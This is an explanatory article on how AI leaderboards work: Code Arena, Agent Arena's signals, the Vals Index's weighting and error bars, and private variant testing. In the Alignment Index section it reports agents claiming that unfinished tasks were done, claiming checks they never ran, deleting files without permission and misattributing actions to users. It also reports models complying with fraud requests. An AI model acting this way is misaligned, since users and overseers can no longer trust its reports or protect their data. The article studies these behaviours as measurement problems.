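At first, Code Arena mainly tested the front end, the part of an application that runs in the user's browser. A full-stack application also has a server and a database. Arena was trying out full-stack tasks by April 2026 and published a ranking for them on July 28.

In the full-stack version, models can build apps with user accounts, stored data and connections to outside services, such as a shop that takes payments. They can run any command in their working environment and search the web for documentation, and the user can put the finished app online. These apps are much closer to commercial software than a page that loses its data when the user closes it.

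The ranking seems to have lasted only a short time as a separate list. Arena's changelog entries up to late October list only one model, Claude Opus 5, as added after the ranking launched. By December 6, the site's coding menu listed only web development from text and from images.

### What a voter can't see in a few minutes

A full-stack app can also fail in more ways that a voter won't notice. For example, an online shop's database may lack row-level security, the rules that restrict each customer to their own records, and another visitor may then be able to read everyone's orders. A voter who creates one account and places an order will see it on the screen and have no reason to suspect a problem.

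This has happened with real apps. Semafor reported in May 2025 that 170 of 1,645 apps made with Lovable, an AI app builder, let anyone read their users' information, such as names and email addresses. The apps looked finished, and Lovable had featured them on its site.

Maintainability is also hard to judge from a preview. An app that repeats the same tax calculation in several places can behave identically to one whose code is divided into well-named parts, but it is harder to update when the tax rate changes. Code Arena's voters can open the source code, but few will read several files before choosing. Other faults appear only after weeks of use, or when two people edit the same record at once. Arena lets users return to a saved session, so some will eventually find such faults, though often after they have voted.

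In BigCodeArena, a similar contest that Zhuo and colleagues described in 2025, voters can run programs in ten languages before choosing between them. The researchers asked AI models to predict more than 4,700 of the human choices, and most predicted better when they could see the results of running the code. This gives some support to Code Arena's use of a live preview. It doesn't show that voters find security holes, because the researchers compared the models' predictions with human preferences, not with a security audit.

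AI agents that operate an app themselves could catch more, because they can press every button and enter letters where the app expects a number, which most voters won't bother to do. But they will miss the exposed orders too, unless somebody tells them to try a second account. In November 2026 Arena reported that such agents improved app evaluation, and that a model trained only on their judgments gained 50 Arena points. A gain of that size suggests that voters do reward apps that work.

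Since July 2026 Arena has also published AutoEval scores, which its *Product Changelog* (2026) says come from AI models based on millions of user preferences. These scores let Arena rate a new model before enough people have voted on it. A model trained to predict people's votes will probably miss whatever voters tend to overlook.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

In Agent Arena, launched on June 4, 2026, a user opens Agent Mode and assigns a task, such as researching a market or repairing a program. Arena gives the task to one randomly chosen model instead of running a battle, and never reveals which model it was. The model can search the web, write files and run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage the user's computer. In one week around the launch, Arena counted 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research,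 planning and work with images or video.

Arena computes the ranking from signals, which are measurements of what users and models did in each session. It started with five signals and has since changed the rules for two and dropped a third from the overall score.

| Signal | Rule at launch | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Unchanged |
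| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | Unchanged |
| Steerability | Whether the model fixes a mistake after the user corrects it | Every turn that Arena can judge, with repeated corrections weighing more |
| Bash reliability | How many commands it takes to recover from a failed one | Failed commands as a share of all commands |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model calls a tool that doesn't exist | Not in the overall score |

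Random assignment is the main strength of the method. If users chose their own models, professional programmers might pick Claude for their hardest jobs, and Claude's results would suffer for it. With random assignment, each model gets about the same mix of easy and hard jobs, and of patient and impatient users. Arena can then treat the sessions as a randomised trial and calculate, for each signal,

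effect of a model = its average result − the average result of all models

Suppose users approve 70% of model A's tasks, 60% of B's and 50% of C's. The average is 60%, so the models' effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If Arena adds a fourth model with 80% approval, the average rises to 65% and A's effect falls to +5, although A hasn't changed. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and then averages the signals equally. In August 2026, Arena (2026) reported the result as a percentage, with Claude Opus 5 first at +12.19%. The scores now look more like Arena scores, with the leader above 1,400, but they don't come from votes between pairs of models.

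The method estimates a model's effect inside Arena's own harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another. Random assignment also makes models comparable only while they are in use at the same time. A model that Arena retired in July and one that it added in November were never assigned sessions from the same pool.

Missing feedback is a more serious problem. Arena can't tell whether a task succeeded if the user closes the window without clicking or commenting. If people tend to leave silently when one model fails but complain when another does, the two models' recorded results will differ even if the models perform equally well. The random draw doesn't prevent this, because it happens before the user decides whether to respond.

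Arena can also switch to another model during a session when a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken, according to its guide to Agent Mode (Arena, 2026). This helps the user but interferes with the measurement, since the second model may get credit for recovering the session or blame for problems the first model caused. The guide doesn't explain how such sessions count in the rankings.

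### What a high score rewards

Agent Arena also publishes separate rankings for different kinds of work. These are four of the top six models in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on November 22, all at max effort.

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
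| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | not available |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19 minutes |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 on task completion. The overall score weights four signals equally, so task completion accounts for 1 of the 107 points, and the rest comes from praise, steerability and bash reliability. Sonnet 5.5 scores highest on task completion but finishes 158 points behind Fable overall. On these figures, a company that mainly wants finished jobs has little reason to pay almost four times as much for Fable as for Opus, though paying more may be reasonable if it expects its staff to spend hours working alongside the model.

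A model's rank also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is 34 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on coding, but 49 points behind it on the overall index that Arena (2026) published on December 6.

### Two rules that ignored good work

Arena originally scored steerability and bash recovery (later renamed bash reliability) only on what happened after a mistake, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit for avoiding them. These two signals made up two-fifths of the overall score at launch.

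Steerability was the first to change, on September 30. In a hypothetical example, two models each handle 100 requests. Model A gets 10 wrong and fixes 8 of them after the user's correction. Model B gets only 2 wrong and fixes 1. Under the old rule, A scored 80% and B scored 50%, although B made far fewer mistakes. The new rule covers every turn that Arena can judge. Leaving aside the extra weight for repeated corrections, A now succeeds in 98 of 110 turns, or 89%, and B in 99 of 102, or 97%.

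The old rule also undid much of the benefit of random assignment, which gives A and B similar requests overall but doesn't ensure that the requests they fail on are equally hard. B's two failures were probably on the hardest requests, where a correction is also least likely to help, while A's ten would have included some easy ones. Comparing how often the models repaired their mistakes was therefore biased against the better model, and more sessions wouldn't have removed the bias.

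The bash signal changed next, on October 12. Bash is a program that runs typed commands, and agents use it to install software, search files and test their work. The old score measured how long a model took to get from a failed command to a successful one. A model that failed 100 times in 1,000 commands got a perfect score if it always succeeded on the next try, while a model that never failed had no recoveries to score. The new score measures the share of commands that fail, which is 10% for the first model and zero for the second.

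Arena also changed how it detects a failure. According to Arena, its simple rules had flagged searches that found nothing and correct tests as failures. Bash returns an error code in both cases, even though the command did its job. The rules also missed some real errors in chains of commands, where bash normally reports only whether the last command succeeded. An AI judge now considers what each command was for, what happened and whether the model caused the problem.

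The new rules are clearly better, though the bash rule has its own weaknesses. A model can lower its failure rate by running many trivial commands. The old rule also added a penalty for giving up after an error, but under the new rule a model that fails once and stops has only one failure counted against it. Task completion should catch some of those cases.

Arena reported that many models moved on the bash list after the change, but it didn't say how far in its announcement. It promised to publish older scores recalculated under the new rules. Without those, a steerability score from early September can't be compared with one from November, even though the name is the same. Arena's guide, as updated on November 18, still describes steerability by the old rule, and it defines bash reliability by the new rule in one place and the old one in another.

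### The Alignment Index

None of these signals directly measures whether a model is honest about its work. In its launch article, Arena described what it called bluffing, in which an agent leaves part of a job undone but presents the result as complete. A user who is fooled may click "approve", so bluffing can raise a model's score for task completion.

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, counts three kinds of behaviour:

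- Unauthorised action means going beyond what the user requested or permitted, for example by deleting files without permission.
- False attribution means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, such as "as you asked, I removed the login page" when the user never asked.
- Deceptive completion means claiming that a task is finished when it isn't. In some sessions, models claimed to have done checks that they had never performed.

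The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 real sessions, which is fewer sessions than Agent Mode handled in one week in June. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

Arena's guide defines the three behaviours but doesn't specify who decides whether one occurred. With 90,000 sessions, some of them hundreds of turns long, the judge is almost certainly an AI model, as it is for bash reliability. Its error rate matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 0.5% of sessions, and the judge catches every real case but also flags 1% of the sessions without it, about two-thirds of the flags will be false. As models improve, false flags make up more of the total, and the ranking depends increasingly on which model's style triggers them.

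*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of real coding sessions, handles this by having an AI judge apply a written procedure to each transcript. The judge records whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe. A case counts as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. The researchers took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases. Arena's definitions don't distinguish between deleting a scratch file and deleting a project. They also don't require intent, so a model that mistakenly reports that it has finished could count as deceptive.

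A low rate on the index is good evidence that a model seldom does these three things during ordinary work on Arena, at least in a form the judge can detect. It is weaker evidence about small differences between models, because the sample averages about 3,300 sessions per model, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 1.3%. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 sessions would probably not appear in the sample.

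How much damage a mistake does also depends on where the agent is working. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux as saying that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder for temporary files and deleted the real folder by mistake. In Arena's sandbox the same error would have destroyed only the files in that session. Arena didn't let agents connect to users' Gmail and Google Drive accounts until late October, after the first edition of the index, so the sessions used for that edition gave models few chances to send an unapproved email.

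Arena's changelog describes the index as a measure of "safety and alignment", but the index doesn't measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests, which is a large part of safety. It counts cases in which an agent departs from the user's wishes or misreports its work, so an agent that faithfully and honestly helps a user commit fraud could have a perfect score. Arena's December preview of 15 open-weight models tested compliance with harmful requests separately. The models complied more often with requests involving fraud (18.9%) than with those involving hacking (11.6%). 凤凰网 reports that average compliance rose from about 15% to 28.8% over five attempts at the same request. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had already taken an action, so a judge who read only the final answer would have recorded a clean refusal.

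## How the Vals Index is put together

The Vals Index is a weighted average of scores from eight benchmarks in four professional fields. Vals AI weights each field by its share of US gross domestic product (GDP). The index uses no votes or user feedback.

### The eight benchmarks

The last two columns show the scores of the first and third models on the index on November 21, 2026.

| Field | Benchmark | The model's job | Share of index | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
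|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Finance Agent v2.1 | Answer an analyst's questions from company filings | 26.1% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| Finance | EMB v1.1 | Build a complex financial model in Excel | 26.1% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 12.2% | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| Coding | Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | Build a working application | 12.2% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
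| Coding | Code Migration v1.1 | Rewrite a program in another language | 12.2% | 85.8% | 75.8% |
| Law | Legal Research Bench | Answer legal questions, citing cases and statutes | 3.9% | 46.2% | 56.3% |
| Law | HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Produce legal documents in long assignments | 3.9% | 5.0% | 19.6% |
| Tax | Tax Agent Bench | Research questions on US corporate tax | 3.3% | 32.1% | 54.9% |

Vals AI counts six of these as private, because it keeps the test questions secret, and two as public. The public ones are Terminal-Bench and, presumably, HLAB, which comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. However, Vals AI runs HLAB on a portion that Harvey keeps private.

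Many of the tasks resemble the work of a junior professional. A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. American health insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on care, depending on the type of plan. The model has to find the figures in the annual reports, work out that Centene spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, and conclude that it came closer in 2020.

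### One tax question, from prompt to score

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) examines how 18 models handled a harder question. A partnership normally pays no income tax, because the partners pay tax on their shares of the profit. New York and California let the partnership pay a state tax itself, and they give each partner a credit for it. The models had to explain how the two states' credits differed in 2025, and whether a partner gets a refund if the credit is larger than the partner's tax bill. New York refunds the excess, but California only lets the partner carry it forward, for up to five years. In California, a partner with a $46,500 credit and a $40,000 tax bill would therefore carry forward $6,500.

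Every model works in the same harness, which lets it search the web, look up a statute by its citation, download documents, query the ones it has saved, and do calculations. It can take any number of steps within three hours, but scores zero on a question if it runs out of time. GPT-5.6 Terra ran out of time on 18 of the 193 test questions, which lowered its score by about seven points.

Only the final answer counts. Tax professionals write a list of checks for each question, about 24 on average, and give each check a weight from 1 to 3. Roughly 40% of the checks are must-pass, and an answer that fails any of those scores zero. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 does the marking, and a separate step verifies the cited sources. In the benchmark's original scoring,

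task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score is the weighted share of checks that the answer passes, and citation quality is the share of its sources that are real and authoritative. An answer that earns 80% of the points but has half of its citations wrong scores 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%.

Since October the index has used a stricter rule called all-pass, under which an answer gets credit only if it passes every check. The sample question has 18 checks, and only Grok 4.6 passed them all. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91% under the original rule but would score zero under all-pass. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero even under the original rule.

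Eleven of those twelve failed the same must-pass check, about how New York treats a partner who receives credits from several partnerships. The question doesn't mention several partnerships, so zero is a harsh mark for leaving the point out, though a careful adviser might cover it anyway.

One of the marks against Fable 5.1 also looks wrong. Vals AI lists "the governing New York statute" among the points the model's answer missed, but the answer's first bullet point cites Article 24-A of the state's Tax Law and the section that creates the credit. The check may require a different provision, or the AI judge may have made a mistake.

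All-pass scoring makes sense if nobody will check the model's work, because a tax memo with one missing form can be as costly as one that is bad throughout. Partial credit is more informative if an expert will finish the job. Fable 5.1 scored 77.6% on the test questions with partial credit and 49.2% under all-pass. All-pass scoring lowered every model's score by 26 to 43 points, which takes 0.8 to 1.4 points off its Vals Index score. The rule can therefore change the gap between two models by more than half a point, and only 0.2 points separate second and third place.

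Strict marking probably also explains the very low HLAB scores. When Vals AI released a separate legal index in October, the best model met 96.3% of HLAB's individual criteria, but no model scored above 27.1% under the scoring method used in the main index.

### From eight scores to one

Vals AI first averages the benchmarks within each field, then combines the fields:

Vals Index = (8.0F + 5.6C + 1.2L + 0.5T) / 15.3

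Here F, C, L and T are a model's averages in finance, coding, law and tax. Each weight is the field's percentage of US GDP, and the weights add up to 15.3. Finance and coding together make up 13.6 of that, or 89% of the total weight.

Claude Fable 5.2 averages 73.45 on the two finance benchmarks, 78.17 on the three coding benchmarks and 25.60 on the two legal ones, and scores 32.10 on tax. Its index score is therefore

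(8.0 × 73.45 + 5.6 × 78.17 + 1.2 × 25.60 + 0.5 × 32.10) / 15.3 = 70.07

The published figure is 70.06. The same calculation gives 69.25 for Gemini 4 Neon, whose published figure is 69.23. The differences come from rounding in the component scores.

| Model | Finance | Coding | Law | Tax | Vals Index | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.45 | 78.17 | 25.60 | 32.10 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
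| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.55 | 72.53 | 37.95 | 54.90 | 69.2 | 59.5 |

If the four fields counted equally, the same scores would put Neon ahead by seven points. Google's four Gemini 4 models would take the first four places among the 15 models with published component scores, and Fable would come eighth. Fable is better at coding, Neon is much better at law and tax, and they are almost level in finance.

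Neon would lead under equal weights, but also if coding's weight alone fell from 5.6 to below about 3.4, or if tax's weight alone rose from 0.5 to about 1.1. First place therefore depends on how accurately the weights represent coding and tax, two of the four fields.

### Is GDP share a sensible weight?

Equal weights would hardly be more neutral, since they would give accounting and tax preparation (about 0.5% of US GDP) as much influence as finance and insurance (about 8%). GDP figures also come from the government, so Vals AI can't quietly adjust them to help a customer, though it still decides which fields to include and which benchmarks represent them.

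Vals AI calls the weighting "a vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy, but a useful proxy. The simplification is clearest in coding. The 5.6% is the share of the whole information sector, which the index uses as the closest available stand-in for software work. That sector also includes film studios, broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies, but it leaves out programmers who work for banks and hospitals. If software work were given half the sector's weight, Neon would be ahead of Fable.

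Vals AI says its tax questions centre on the work of a large company's own tax department. But the weight for tax is based on firms that sell accounting and tax services, so it leaves out in-house departments. The 8% weight for finance includes bank branches and insurance claims offices, although the two finance benchmarks test analysts' work.

Even perfect figures for each field would measure only how much the field produces today, not how much of its work AI could do or how much a better model would add. The four fields also cover only 15.3% of the economy, and the index includes little of the main business of a hospital or a manufacturer.

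A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on how far apart the models score on it, as well as on its weight. Among the 15 models with published component scores, EMB scores range from 70.0% to 77.4% and Code Migration scores from 57.3% to 87.4%. After weighting, those ranges amount to 1.9 and 3.7 points on the index, so Code Migration separates the models more than EMB does, even though it has less than half the weight.

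Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* instead describes a separate index for each profession, with capabilities weighted by how often they appear in that profession's tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. This approach is better for choosing a model for a particular job, though it depends on somebody's judgement of which capabilities a task needs. GDP weights make more sense for an investor who wants a rough figure across several industries.

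### What the error bars measure

Vals AI publishes a standard error with each score and calculates it in two ways. For a benchmark that each model takes once, it divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For example, a pass rate of 32.1% on 193 tax questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. This measures how much the score would typically vary if the test contained a different sample of similar questions.

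For Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, each model takes the whole test three times, and the standard error is calculated from the differences between the three scores. If a model scored 69%, 70% and 71%, the standard deviation would be 1 point and the standard error 1/√3, or about 0.6 points. This measures how much the model's score varies when it repeats the same questions. It doesn't account for how the score might change with a different set of questions.

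The two methods can give very different results. Finance Agent v2 had 450 test questions. If each answer were scored simply as right or wrong, a single run at 70% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points by the first method, nearly four times the 0.6 in the example. Three runs are also too few to estimate run-to-run variation well. The error bar for Finance Agent, which makes up about a quarter of the index, is therefore probably too narrow to show how the model would do on new questions.

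The standard error of the whole index combines those of its parts:

SE = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + w₈²SE₈²) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Here each w is a benchmark's weight. If all eight benchmarks had a standard error of 2 points, the index's standard error would be about 0.9 points, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. Fable's lead over Neon is smaller than that, at 0.8 points. But separate error bars make comparisons look less certain than they are, because both models answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores. A standard error for the difference between two models would be more useful.

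### The Code Migration subset

Running Code Migration in full is expensive, so the index uses part of it. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) describes the full test. The model is given 30 open-source programs in five languages and has to rewrite each one in the other four, which makes 120 tasks. It also has to rewrite ten programs in Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks and government agencies still depend on. The model works offline. The grader then runs hidden tests, roughly 100 to 400 for each of the 120 tasks, to check whether the new program behaves like the old one. A separate checker gives zero to submissions that cheat, for example by wrapping the original program or storing the expected outputs.

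The index keeps all 10 COBOL tasks but only 50 of the 120 others. Vals AI chose the 50 with a Monte Carlo search, which tries many random selections and looks for one that reproduces the full results. A selection can fit the models used in the search partly by luck, so Vals AI also tested the 50 tasks on models it had left out. The average error was 0.8 points overall and 1.1 on the models left out.

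Those figures are for version 1.0 of the benchmark. On the current version, the score on the same tasks differs from the full score by 1.4 points on average, and no model moves more than two places on the Code Migration list. An error of 1.4 points changes a model's index score by about 0.2, slightly more than the gap between fourth and fifth place.

Scores for individual models can be further off. In October Vals AI gave GPT-6 Astra's full score as 80.6%, but the index table shows 78.0%. The difference lowers the model's index score by about 0.3 points, too little to change its rank. Using the subset is a reasonable shortcut, and it affects the ranking much less than the choice of weights does.

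### Why scores from different months don't compare

Vals AI changed the recipe six times between May and October 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 4 | Added Vibe Code Bench and dropped law, whose only benchmark was saturated |
| May 13 | Moved to Finance Agent v2 |
| May 27 | Moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| August 13 (v2) | Added EMB, Code Migration and two legal benchmarks; dropped CorpFin, a finance test, and SWE-bench Verified, a saturated coding test |
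| September 25 (v2.1) | Added tax and moved to the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| October 19 (v2.2) | Revised four benchmarks and applied all-pass scoring to tax |

Most of these changes had good reasons. Some removed saturated tests, and others added harder tasks closer to the work companies now give AI. But because the tests changed, a score from July isn't directly comparable to one from November.

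Kimi K3's results show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. In early August it was third on Vals AI's *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026), which combined the main index's older set of benchmarks with two tests involving images. It scored 73.4%, 0.7 points behind Claude Fable 5. Two days later Code Migration was added to the main index, and on the first version of that benchmark Kimi K3 scored 16.1% and Fable 5 scored 55.1%. In November, Kimi K3 was 32nd on the Vals Index. Newer models had overtaken it, but its own score was also much lower, at 51.0%, because the tasks were different.

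A new version of a benchmark can change results even when the task is much the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 69.8% on Code Migration v1.0 and 86.9% on v1.1, which has a different harness and revised tests. On Finance Agent v2, Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.8 points. On v2.1, which has new AI judges and revised questions and marking criteria, Opus led by 0.2 points. Opus's score rose by 9.3 points between the two versions, adding about 2.4 points to its index score, although the model's name and version hadn't changed.

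Scores can also change within one version of the index. On v2.2, Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an index score of 71.31% soon after the model's release in November, but by November 21 the score was 70.06%. The model's Vibe Code Bench score had fallen from 93.8% to 83.5%, which accounts for the whole drop. Other models' scores on that benchmark fell by similar amounts, so the cause was evidently a change to the test or its grading, but the index's list of updates has no entry for it. Someone who compared a new model's score from late November with Fable's launch score would have underrated the new model by more than a point relative to Fable.

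Models on the same page on the same day are safe to compare, because the current list uses the current version of the index for all of them. Vals AI keeps older versions in an archive. Scores on a single unchanged benchmark are a better guide to progress over time than the index is.

### Private questions

The main advantage of Vals AI's benchmarks over older public ones is that their test sets are private, which makes it much harder for providers to train models on the questions. But to test a model that runs on its provider's servers, an evaluator has to send it the questions, and a dishonest provider could record them, although it wouldn't receive the marking criteria. The limit on runs that Li and colleagues describe reduces this risk but can't remove it.

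Companies can also license a second set of questions, called the private validation set, to test models themselves. For tax, it has 193 questions, as many as the test itself, with the same mix of categories. Vals AI provides statistical evidence that results on the two sets correlate, so a bank could use the licensed set to compare models privately, and a model provider could use it to practise for the test. That practice might improve the model's tax work in general, or it might mainly teach the model what the graders look for, such as mentioning every related rule. Readers couldn't tell which had happened from the scores alone, and the licence terms and customers aren't public.

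Outsiders can read five of the 391 tax questions and 27 of the 927 in Finance Agent v2, and they can run the harness for both. They can judge from this what kind of work the tests involve, but they can't find a wrong reference answer or an unfair check among the questions that count. They could see the odd mark against Fable 5.1 only because that question was public.

Private benchmarks do contain faults, since Vals AI has revised the questions, tests or marking criteria of several of them. Users of a public benchmark can report such problems, but in a private one the evaluator or its partners have to find them. AI judges make faults harder to find. EMB's judge, GPT-6 Luna, is itself on the index, and outsiders can't check how often it agrees with a finance professional. The tax benchmark's judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, shows no obvious favouritism, as two OpenAI models had the lowest all-pass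 scores there in September.

On balance, private questions are the better choice for a ranking that matters so much to providers. But they require readers to trust the evaluator instead of the providers. Publishing a few more questions, with full marking records, would make that trust easier to justify.

### Two other recipes

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a broader index with simpler weights. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives 25% of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is also in the Vals Index. The others include research-level physics problems and 657 private office-automation tasks. A model scores zero on an office-automation task if it does something the task forbids. The index also gives 5% of its weight to avoiding false answers, separately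 from getting answers right.

The largest knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase, gives each model a chess-like rating based on its score on fixed checks and on AI judges' comparisons of its reports with other models' reports. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a model rated 100 points higher scores 5 percentage points higher on this test. Because the test has a weight of 15%, that model gains 0.75 points on the index.

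The same model can have very different scores on the two indices. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on the Intelligence Index, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. It scores 54.35% on the Vals Index. The percentages depend on how hard the chosen tests are, so the difference doesn't mean that either index is wrong. Neither number is the share of real work that the model can do.

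Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't use chosen weights at all. It assumes that a single number, C, describes each model's general ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results. This is similar to how Arena calculates its scores, except that benchmarks replace some of the opponents. A model doesn't have to take every test, and scores stay comparable when a harder benchmark replaces an old one, as long as enough models have taken both. Epoch AI's method is therefore better suited than the Vals Index to measuring progress over several years.

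Epoch AI's index also gives uncertain estimates. Vyas's *LLM Benchmark Results*, which combines several published indices into one, gives Epoch AI's less weight for models with a wide confidence interval. The assumption that each model has one general ability also poorly fits models like Fable 5.2 and Neon, which are nearly equal in finance but 23 points apart in tax.

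## Testing private variants and publishing only the best

A provider can test many versions of a model on Arena in private and release the one with the highest score. That version may be the best, but it may also have been lucky with its voters, or suit Arena's voters better than it suits other people. In 2025 a group of researchers argued publicly with Arena about how much this practice distorts the ranking. The two sides published enough figures to settle most of the argument.

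### How Arena tests an unreleased model

Arena tests an unreleased model under a code name until it has at least 1,000 votes, reports the result only to the provider and then removes the model. The public list doesn't record the test. If the provider later releases the model, its score stays preliminary until Arena has "enough fresh votes", but Arena doesn't specify how many that is.

The rules have changed several times. The table draws on LMArena's policy of May 27, 2025, a September 2025 entry in Arena's changelog, Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, and the policy in force in autumn 2026.

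| In force by | Rule | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | After private tests of more than 10 models at once, scores stay preliminary (then called "provisional") until 2,000 fresh votes arrive | A score picked from a very large group looks like any other score |
| September 2025 | Every model that had a private test starts with a preliminary score | A provider avoids the mark by testing 10 models or fewer |
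| April 2026 | To get a score listed before release, a provider must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, do so within two weeks and give Arena access for 30 days | A provider ranks one version and releases another, or withdraws the model once it has its rank |
| Autumn 2026 | Only models offered worldwide by their original maker qualify | A company ranks a product built on someone else's model, or a model that few people can use |

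Arena has also loosened some of its commitments. It no longer commits to a fixed number of fresh votes, previously 2,000. In May 2025 LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public list from July onwards, but in its 2026 policies it promises only "a fraction of the data".

In April 2026 a provider could also choose the system prompt for the test of a public model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, so a provider could use it to ask for the style that voters like. The current policy no longer mentions this choice and doesn't specify who writes the prompt.

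None of these versions sets a fixed limit on how many variants a provider can test or requires Arena to publish the number. A reader who sees a preliminary score can't tell whether the provider picked the model from two variants or forty.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The most detailed study of private testing on Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers from Cohere and several universities and institutes. Some of them had submitted Cohere's models to Arena and began asking questions because Arena seemed to show one of those models less often than competing models. Willison called it "quite a salty paper" and noted that the researchers had a stake in the matter.

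The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles with statistics on 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena had removed private tests from the published records, so the researchers had to look for those themselves. From January to March 2025, they started 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. Arena filters out battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the scores.

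The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on Arena's separate list for questions about images, and found none from academic labs. They identified the variants by asking each model who made it, which is an imperfect test. Some of Arena's own experimental models, which pass requests on to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT. Two of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on a single answer each. But most of the 27 variants named Meta or its Llama models a dozen times or more, and Arena didn't dispute the count in its reply.

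The researchers suspect the practice began earlier. A Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, a ChatGPT model replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They argue that Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it was probably testing several at once. This is a reasonable guess, but the dates alone don't prove it.

Private tests also give providers data. A provider that runs its own model receives every request that Arena's users send to that model, so testing more variants brings in more requests. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, which have more permissive licences, received 8.9%.

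Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in about 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, while the highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Each figure is the highest of many small daily samples, so the comparison exaggerates the usual difference, much as the best of many private scores is too high. Part of the difference was deliberate. Under the May 2025 policy, LMArena gave a new model five times the ordinary weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and each of the top ten models three times the ordinary weight. This favours providers that release often and already rank high.

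To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
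|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The version with the most Arena data won 112% more often than the version with none, equivalent to a rise of about 200 points in Arena score. The researchers cite the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the gain was specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because practice with chat requests wouldn't normally help a model answer multiple-choice questions. Chat requests from another site would have made a better comparison.

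Some of the gain could come from repeated requests. Of the requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a provider with many requests from one month already has some of those its models will be tested on the next.

The researchers also criticised how Arena retired models. Arena had officially listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. The share was somewhat higher for open-weight (88%) and open-source models (89%) than for proprietary ones (80%), though some of the open models may have been older or weaker.

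Retiring a model can distort the scores of those that remain. In a simulation with four invented models, the researchers retired one just before the mix of tasks changed, and all four ended up in the wrong order. In another, some models had too few opponents in common, and the ranking was again wrong. But the researchers didn't show that either problem had changed the order of the leading models on the real list.

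### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six of the paper's claims. Two are about how much private testing can raise a score, and these are harder to settle than the other four because they take some arithmetic.

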